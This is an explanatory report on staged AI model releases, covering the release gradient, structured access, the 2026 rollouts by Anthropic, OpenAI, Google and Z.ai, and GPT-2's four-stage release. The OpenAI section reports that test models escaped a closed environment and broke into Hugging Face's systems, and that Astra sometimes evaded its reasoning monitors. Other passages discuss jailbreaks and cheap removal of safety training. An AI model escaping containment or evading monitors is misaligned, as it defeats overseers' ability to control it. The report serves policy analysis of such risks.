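# Staged release of AI models and when holding one back is justified

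## What does it mean to release AI in stages?

Staged release means making an AI model, or a series of increasingly strong models, available in planned steps, with time between the steps to study the effects. A developer might give a new model to a few partner companies first, then to paying customers, then to everyone. OpenAI made the term familiar in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Developers do this to find problems while few people face them and there is still time to change course. How far a developer can change course depends on the access it has already given, because it can switch off a chatbot but cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

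### From training to open weights

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training. The first phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. A second phase, post-training, refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The developer then has a working model that nobody outside the company has used.

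At this point, staff can start using the model inside the company, whether or not there are plans to release it. Outsiders learn little about this stage, and even specialists know little about how companies test and safeguard systems they don't release.

With hosted access, outsiders can use a model without getting a copy of it. The model runs on the developer's servers, and people use it in an app or have their own software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, refuse certain requests or close an account. It can also choose who uses the model. Gated access limits use to people or organizations that the developer or a government has approved, while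 general availability opens the model to any paying customer or member of the public.

If a model has open weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. People often call such models "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

If the developer of a closed model learns of misuse, it can, at least in theory, restrict or block access, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer of an open model can ask download sites to remove the file, which deters casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore describe open-weight release as one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model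 at any time but nobody can reverse the release.

A model's safeguards can be lost once its weights are released. Filters that screen requests run on the developer's servers, so they are not included with the weights. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are included, but they can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

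The need for expensive hardware does slow people down. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which is what people can use in practice. By the paper's figures, running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, on one's own machines took at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. But people can rent such chips, and Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else.

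Hosted access is not fully reversible either. Closing it stops further use but doesn't undo what users have already made or learned with the model. For example, they may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model's weights stay private. The weights of a hosted model can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, though it falls by far the most when the weights can be downloaded.

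### The release gradient and structured access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes AI release as a scale of six levels, whereas people often argue about it as a choice between open and closed. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, based the scale on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. Her levels and examples appear below, with what each level implies for reversing a release.

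| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | GPT-2 | Depends on the stage reached |
| Hosted | Use through an app or website | Midjourney | Yes |
| API | Use through the customer's own software | GPT-3 at its launch | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
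| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

Each step down the table lets outside researchers examine more and gives the developer less control. Solaiman argued that open release makes misuse harder to stop, while closed release leaves a few rich companies to decide what the technology does and for whom. She also found that developers restricted their language models more often after GPT-2, especially the large companies with the most powerful models.

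"Staged" differs from the other levels because it describes how access to a model changes over time, while levels such as "hosted" and "downloadable" describe the access available at one point. Solaiman noted that GPT-2, which she classed as a staged release because of how it first came out, might count as downloadable by 2023. It is probably clearer to think of staged release as a series of steps along the gradient. In most staged releases, the step from API to download deserves the most care. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks the gradient at that step because everything a developer does beforehand matters more when nothing can be undone afterwards.

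Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named the middle of the release gradient "structured access". *Structured access* (2022) describes an arrangement in which people interact with an AI system at arm's length, under the developer's control. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second requirement rules out handing over the weights, since a user who holds them can change the model at will.

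Shevlane's main example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Researchers and companies sent it text through an API and got text back. OpenAI's rules forbade some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who broke them. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter account for a general audience, Shevlane connects structured access to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time the effects of a technology are clear, they are already irreversible. Structured access gives developers more time to respond, because people can use and study a model while the developer can still narrow its scope or withdraw it if it does serious harm. Shevlane did not think that keeping models entirely private was safe, because outsiders cannot check them. Keeping them private also wastes their benefits.

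Structured access and staged release often go together, but neither requires the other. A company can keep a model behind an API permanently, with no later stage planned. It can also stage a release without structured access, for example by publishing the weights of a small model and then those of a larger one. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back and can only decide whether to release the next model.

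### Four things a developer can stage

The term has loosened since 2019, and people now use it for at least four different practices.

A developer can release a weak version of a model first, watch what people do with it, and then release stronger versions. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes from smallest to largest.

A developer can release a model to a few users first and then to more. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works, as part of a catalog of safety measures that it lists without recommending any. The model goes first to a small, selected group through a hosted API, where the developer can update it or shut it down with little disruption, and the group then grows. If the model has a flaw, fewer people encounter it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*,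 organizations must register to use the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that are most able to break into computer systems. Such a limit can be a first stage or a lasting arrangement, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which.

A third option is to give everyone the same model but add some features later, or loosen safeguards such as a strict filter over time. Early users of GPT-3 could only send text and receive a continuation. OpenAI later let them fine-tune the model and obtain embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that other software can compare and sort.

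The fourth is the move from hosted access to open weights. The clearest recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting these flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got the model first, followed by wider access and an API, and then the weights. Some advocates of openness would start the sequence earlier. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) includes an interview with a technical expert who suggested releasing research papers and the general design first, then an API or a test site, and finally the weights.

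GLM-5.3 also shows how the four kinds of staging can be combined. Z.ai staged the users, the weights and the features, keeping the most sensitive exploit functions for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Such a restriction can hold only while the model stays on the company's servers. Once the weights are released, people with enough skill and hardware can try to unlock any ability the model has.

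Two weeks with security partners may well be enough to learn whether a model can break into a particular kind of system, but it seems far too short to learn what the public will do with it. Solaiman thought that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of staging, and Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said it was to his knowledge the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Neither judgment is quite independent, because Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework together and Wagner gave feedback on it.

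### One model or a series of models

All four kinds can happen over the life of a single model. Developers also release a series of models, each stronger than the last, and people call this staged or gradual too. The two approaches differ in what the developer knows when it takes the next step.

When a company gives more people access to the same model, what it learned from the first hundred users applies directly to what the next million will be able to do, although a larger group will include more people with bad intentions. A successor has abilities that the earlier model lacked, so the absence of problems with the old model is weaker evidence that the new one is safe. GPT-2 fits both descriptions, since its four sizes were a single project and also a short series of stronger models.

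Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own coding test, although the two share a base model. Z.ai credits the improvement to post-training. A developer can therefore produce a markedly stronger model without training a new base model, which is the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in training data, post-training, design, tools or mode of release. On that advice, a move from API access to open weights calls for new tests even if the weights are unchanged.

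### Permitted steps and the two reasons for withholding them

A permitted step is a release that current law and the developer's own rules allow. Developers usually set out their rules in a safety framework, a public document that specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, under different names. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and each company writes its own, so one developer's rules may permit a release that another's forbid.

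The framework Tse and colleagues wrote for open-weight models is an example of such rules. A model in the green zone may be released with its weights. A model in the yellow zone may be released only under restrictions or in stages, for example through an API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. A model in the red zone is not released. A step is "permitted" if the rules allow it, whether or not it is wise. A developer withholds a permitted step when it decides against a release it was free to make, or limits a model to selected users when it could have offered it to everyone.

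The obvious reason to withhold a step is that the step itself is risky. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open models, comparing their danger with that of closed models and older tools such as web search. If a model explains how to write a scam email no better than a search engine does, its marginal risk for that use is close to zero. It is fair to demand this comparison, but researchers have seldom made it. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that past studies had mostly failed to establish whether open models add marginal risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) draws from the same concern the strict rule that developers should tie each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and should not release a model that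 cannot be released safely.

Developers who judge each model only by its marginal risk can miss the risk that builds up over a series, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten models in a row each raise the yearly chance of some serious harm by a tenth over the model before. No single release looks alarming, yet after the tenth the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound into a large one even if every release seems acceptable by itself.

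The other reason to withhold a release is that, even if it is harmless itself, it may make a more dangerous one more likely, perhaps because it sets a precedent or because rivals hurry to respond. This is a slippery slope argument, which objects to an acceptable step because it leads toward an unacceptable one. Such arguments have a mixed reputation.

The two reasons are easy to confuse, especially with open weights. If strangers strip the safeguards from a published model and use it to attack a hospital, the harm comes later but is still a risk of the original release, because no developer had to release anything further for it to happen. The second reason applies only when the harm depends on someone deciding to make another release. Better safeguards on today's model reduce the first risk but may do nothing about the second. A believable promise to stop before the dangerous release would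 address the second risk, but it wouldn't make today's model any safer.

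## How were the strongest models of 2026 released?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld some or all of their strongest models from the public for part of 2026, mainly because the models had become very good at breaking into computer systems. Such models can find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that uses those flaws to get in. The same ability that helps a hospital's security team find and repair weak points can help a criminal attack the hospital. All three companies therefore gave selected defenders early access or a less restricted version. The companies differed in how long they made everyone else wait and in what they then released to them.

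### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not sell it to the public. It offered the model only through a program to secure important software, described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50.

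Anthropic said it wanted to give these organizations a head start. A period in which selected defenders have a model before its wider release is a defender-first window. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general strength in programming, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its flaws. If that is right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking, so it has to control who uses the model or what they can do with it.

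The partners paid $25 for every million tokens they sent and $125 for every million they got back (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover much of this cost, and promised to donate $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security.

Eight weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because the first group had included few organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and because many of the newcomers maintain code that other organizations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the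 model.

By then the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This count does not show how many the partners fixed or whether the head start protected anyone. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to checking the findings, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and patching the flaws.

Anthropic also explained why it could not restrict access to the model for long. It expected many other AI companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools to prepare. Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations, so even a much larger version would have left out most defenders.

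### One model in two versions

On June 9, Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available immediately and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the public got a model about as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April, but with restrictions on certain subjects.

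Fable 5's restrictions rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. If they find none, Fable 5 answers with its full capabilities. If they flag the request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic had already used classifiers on weaker Claude models and expanded their coverage for this launch.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. This average can mislead because rerouting mostly affects people in a few professions. A biologist or security researcher could encounter it every day, while an accountant may never encounter it.

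The classifiers cover three subjects. In cybersecurity, they block exploits and the other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass them.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology and chemistry questions about weapons. With Fable 5 it rerouted most requests in both fields, because it was no longer certain that blocking the narrow set was enough. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models, Anthropic's name for models at this level, predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not specifically trained them for the task. The test used a kind of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies,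 but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The third subject is distillation. The classifiers look for large-scale attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model, which its owner could then release without safeguards.

Anthropic removes only the safeguards relevant to a vetted user's work. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity restrictions for Glasswing partners, while a planned program for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity ones. Mythos 5 and Fable both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but customers need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5.

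This design lets Anthropic narrow or widen the restrictions without training another model. It later adjusted the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. But the model behind the classifiers keeps its full abilities, so someone who gets past them, or who passes the vetting under false pretenses, can use a model that Anthropic considers dangerous in the wrong hands. The design also depends on hosted access.

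Anthropic added a rule to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some of the staging was unrelated to safety. Anthropic expected more demand than it could serve, so it included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22. After that, it planned to charge separately for the model until it had more computing capacity.

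Anthropic released new versions after the US government made it temporarily suspend both models. Fable 5.1 was out by September 3, when OpenAI compared its own new model with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, again as one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a lower price of $8 and $40 per million tokens. It also describes more finely divided rerouting, with most flagged cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up the rerouting themselves.

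Access to the restricted version also became more systematic. Anthropic had picked the first Glasswing partners, but by version 5.2 security teams could apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cybersecurity program also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are not Mythos-class models, so the restrictions now apply to certain abilities across several models. Anthropic meanwhile loosened its data rule. Until a new monitoring system was ready, eligible customers could keep existing agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data.

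### From "yet to develop" to release in a week

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" them. On June 9 it wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Journalists noticed the larger reversal since April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic had initially deemed the model too dangerous to release, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted that caution with a public version less than three months later. Anthropic said that in April it had already hoped to release such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. That condition explains the reversal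 since April, but not why Anthropic's assessment of its safeguards changed between June 2 and June 9.

Anthropic is very unlikely to have built the safeguards between June 2 and June 9, since it said it had been improving them for months. By the launch, outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break them in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, and customers had tried Fable 5 in advance. Anthropic probably had a nearly finished system on June 2 and was still testing it. If so, "yet to develop" is a defensible way to describe safeguards that had not passed their tests, but readers could not tell from it that a general release might be days away.

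Anthropic also released Fable 5 with less precise safeguards than it had described. On June 2 it had said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, because the same knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders. The safeguards on Fable 5 were strong, but they blocked most of biology, which is much easier than blocking only the dangerous part. Anthropic acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests, and wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model safely as soon as it could.

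The standard for robustness also seems to have shifted since April, when the condition was reliable prevention of misuse. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that ruling out every universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on nearly any request, is probably impossible. Its goal was to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. This is a weaker promise than April's, though it may well be the most that any developer can achieve.

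The evidence that Fable 5 met even this standard was mixed. The bug bounty turned up no universal jailbreak, and the outside organizations that Anthropic hired found none that worked on long tasks. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But a well-funded attacker would invent new techniques and spread an attack over many messages, which is harder to defend against. The least reassuring result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this result and still released the model.

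Based on the evidence, the release looks reasonable if Anthropic can catch a jailbreak before it spreads, which no test before launch could show. It is harder to say whether Anthropic kept to its own condition, "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", because the condition included no test or score and only Anthropic could decide when it had been met.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak program

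OpenAI faced the same decision in August. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for more protection. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies.

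OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and now believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar order to Anthropic, but much faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". The first organizations were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). They could expect a lead of days, whereas the first Glasswing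 partners had nine weeks before Fable 5 came out.

OpenAI could move faster partly because it was withholding a feature. The public version of Astra would review code for flaws and write patches, but it refused more advanced work such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used. A small group of testers got that ability first, and other approved defenders were to get it later. Anthropic had split Fable and Mythos similarly, but Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a weaker model, while Astra refuses them.

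Astra refuses harmful requests, classifiers screen the requests it receives, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. The other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so members of the public may not all get quite the same model.

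Other safeguards protect against the model itself. In July, OpenAI models in testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. For Astra, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and that can pause or stop a task. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that these tests were designed to provoke evasion, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was still releasing a stronger model when one of its protections had become less reliable.

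OpenAI introduced two levels of Daybreak on August 10 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both individuals and organizations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. From September 1, it also required individual accounts to log in with a physical security key.

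The two levels differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model still had its trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. For the most sensitive work, useful access therefore depends on whether OpenAI approves someone for Red.

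GPT-5.6 Sol had started as a limited preview at the government's request, a process that OpenAI said should not become the long-term default. On September 29, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that GPT-6.1, the next model after Astra, was likely to face delays. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, this time through all the main channels at once: ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, for Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education users (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its account of the model's safety tests.

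GPT-6.2 Astra is the stronger of the two models, so OpenAI did not base the length of each rollout on ability alone. It may have judged that its experience with the first Astra also applied to the second.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google released two versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn, both to cyber defenders first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that was "rolling out soon". Trusted defenders got it immediately. Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers were next, with no date for a general launch.

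Defenders had Argon for about two weeks before most other users. Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on October 13. Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026), a summary of Google's monthly review, places Argon's global release two weeks before Google announced Argon's successor, Carbon, on October 28.

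Google first released Carbon, which it called its strongest model yet, under tighter limits, giving it to the US government for testing and to some members of its Fairwind Program for trusted defenders. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that most developers and businesses would have to wait. Google promised them the model "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and improving the safeguards.

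Google was using the restricted period to work on safeguards with a small group of users. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this work after general release, when they expected to loosen safeguards that blocked too much. Google's approach exposes fewer people to early mistakes, but a trial with only trusted defenders doesn't test the safeguards against the people they are supposed to stop.

### Which practices have become norms?

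The table sets out the main releases.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got it | Terms and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations | Gated access through Project Glasswing |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | General availability | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8; Anthropic keeps data for 30 days |
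| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | No cybersecurity restrictions; Anthropic keeps data for 30 days |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organizations, then paying users and developers within days | Refuses exploit work; monitors can stop a task |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Trusted defenders, then a global release about two weeks later | Paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next in line |
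| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | The US government and some Fairwind defenders | Google improves safeguards before a wider release |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | General availability | Most flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, biology requests to Opus 5 |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Access through two verification programs |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying users and developers at the same time | System card on the day of release |

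The clearest norm is giving defenders special access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a program for this, and Z.ai gave security partners GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. These competitors all adopted the practice within about seven months. All three American companies also involved the US government before or during the restricted stage, although it is less clear how freely they chose to.

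A second practice is probably becoming a norm. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the public a model with strict cybersecurity safeguards and let approved users have the same abilities with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has made this a lasting arrangement, limiting its Mythos line to approved users from April to November, through four versions, while making more kinds of users eligible. OpenAI seems to be doing the same, since Anthropic's November comparison includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber. Similar programs for biology are less common, and of the three companies Anthropic has gone furthest with them.

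There is no norm for how long defenders should have a model to themselves. The first Glasswing partners had nine weeks, Argon's defenders about two, and Astra's first users a few days. The companies also disagree on whether to reroute a risky request or refuse it, and on how long to keep customers' data. Anthropic made 30-day retention the rule for its strongest models, and three months later OpenAI let eligible API customers use Astra with no data retention.

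The companies also have no common test for ending a restricted stage. Anthropic waited for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, OpenAI for safeguards that sufficiently minimized severe harm, and Google for feedback and better guardrails. In each case, the company that wants to sell the model decides whether the condition has been met.

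## What does one stage teach about the next?

Companies that release a model in stages expect to learn something at each stage that makes the next one safer. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The argument is that a small step exposes faults while few people rely on the model and mistakes are easy to fix. Small steps also give society time to adapt. People who have seen a mediocre machine-written article may be quicker to doubt a good one, and newspapers and lawmakers can respond before the technology improves. If a developer kept its models private for years and then released the best one, everyone would have to adjust to the whole change at once.

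Some faults appear only after release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one of its safeguards limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when it applied. Anthropic at first defended the restriction when critics objected. It then told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said "we made the wrong tradeoff". Tests before the launch would probably have missed this problem, because the safeguard worked as intended and Anthropic had misjudged how people would react to it.

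But the argument holds only if a fault shows up at the early stage, where somebody can notice it, and the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply. GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 are good test cases because their developers said beforehand that they hoped to learn from the release.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The full model had 1.5 billion numerical weights, called parameters. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of coherent text, though this usually took a few tries. About half of its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

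OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the company's language model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version with 124 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

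In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company changed its position in May and adopted what it called a staged release. The first stage therefore began as a decision to withhold the model and became part of a sequence only later.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI shared |
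|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes; the two larger models, with partners only |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A final report |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which it later revised.)

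The May decision shows how little one release may depend on the results of the previous one. OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, the demand for good uses, what it knew about actual use, and how soon others would build and publish similar models. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one, but much less risky than the full model and already within reach of many other groups. That last reason did not depend on how the first release had gone.

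OpenAI made better use of the waiting time by letting outsiders study text from models it had not yet released. The samples it published in May included about 250,000 texts for each combination of model size and settings. Researchers could start working on ways to recognize the full model's writing six months before the public could run it.

### What the GPT-2 studies found

Four research institutions studied both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether people believed the models' text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect it. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the models. The University of Oregon developed probes to examine the models' biases.

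Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. As OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. The gap is small, but a person had chosen some of the samples to imitate a disinformation campaign. The result therefore measures what a person can do with GPT-2, and the model would have done worse alone. It also measures only whether people believed one article, which is much easier to achieve than changing their vote.

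In November, OpenAI reported that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, and doubling the size again added only 0.19. Anyone who had studied the third stage could have made a good guess about the fourth. This is the best evidence from GPT-2 that people can learn something about the next stage from the current one, and it concerns a quality that improved smoothly with size.

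The detection results were less encouraging. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would have to be right between 99.9% and 99.99% of the time, but the available methods reached only the low to mid 90s. Accuracy fell further when someone had fine-tuned the model. People write most articles, so even a small error rate wrongly flags many of them. If 10,000 of a million articles came from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly flag 49,500 human articles, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9%, the share would drop to about one in eleven. OpenAI's detector for the full model, which it published in November, caught about 95% of the model's text.

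By November, the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that such misuse was possible but not how many extremists were doing it. OpenAI's August post described Oregon's bias study without giving results. Bias is probably one of the easier faults to find early, because all four sizes were trained on the same web pages and the smallest is likely to share many of the largest one's biases.

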